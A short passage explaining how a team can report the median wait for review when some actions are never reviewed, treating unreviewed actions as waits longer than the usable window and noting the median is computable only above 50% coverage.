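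A team can avoid this error by counting each unreviewed action as a wait of unknown length that exceeds the usable window. It then can't calculate an average, but it can calculate the median as long as reviewers reach more than half of all actions in time. At 67% coverage, half of all actions equals three-quarters of the reviewed ones, so the median is the wait that three-quarters of the reviewed actions do not exceed. If coverage falls below 50%, the team can report only that the median is longer than the window.
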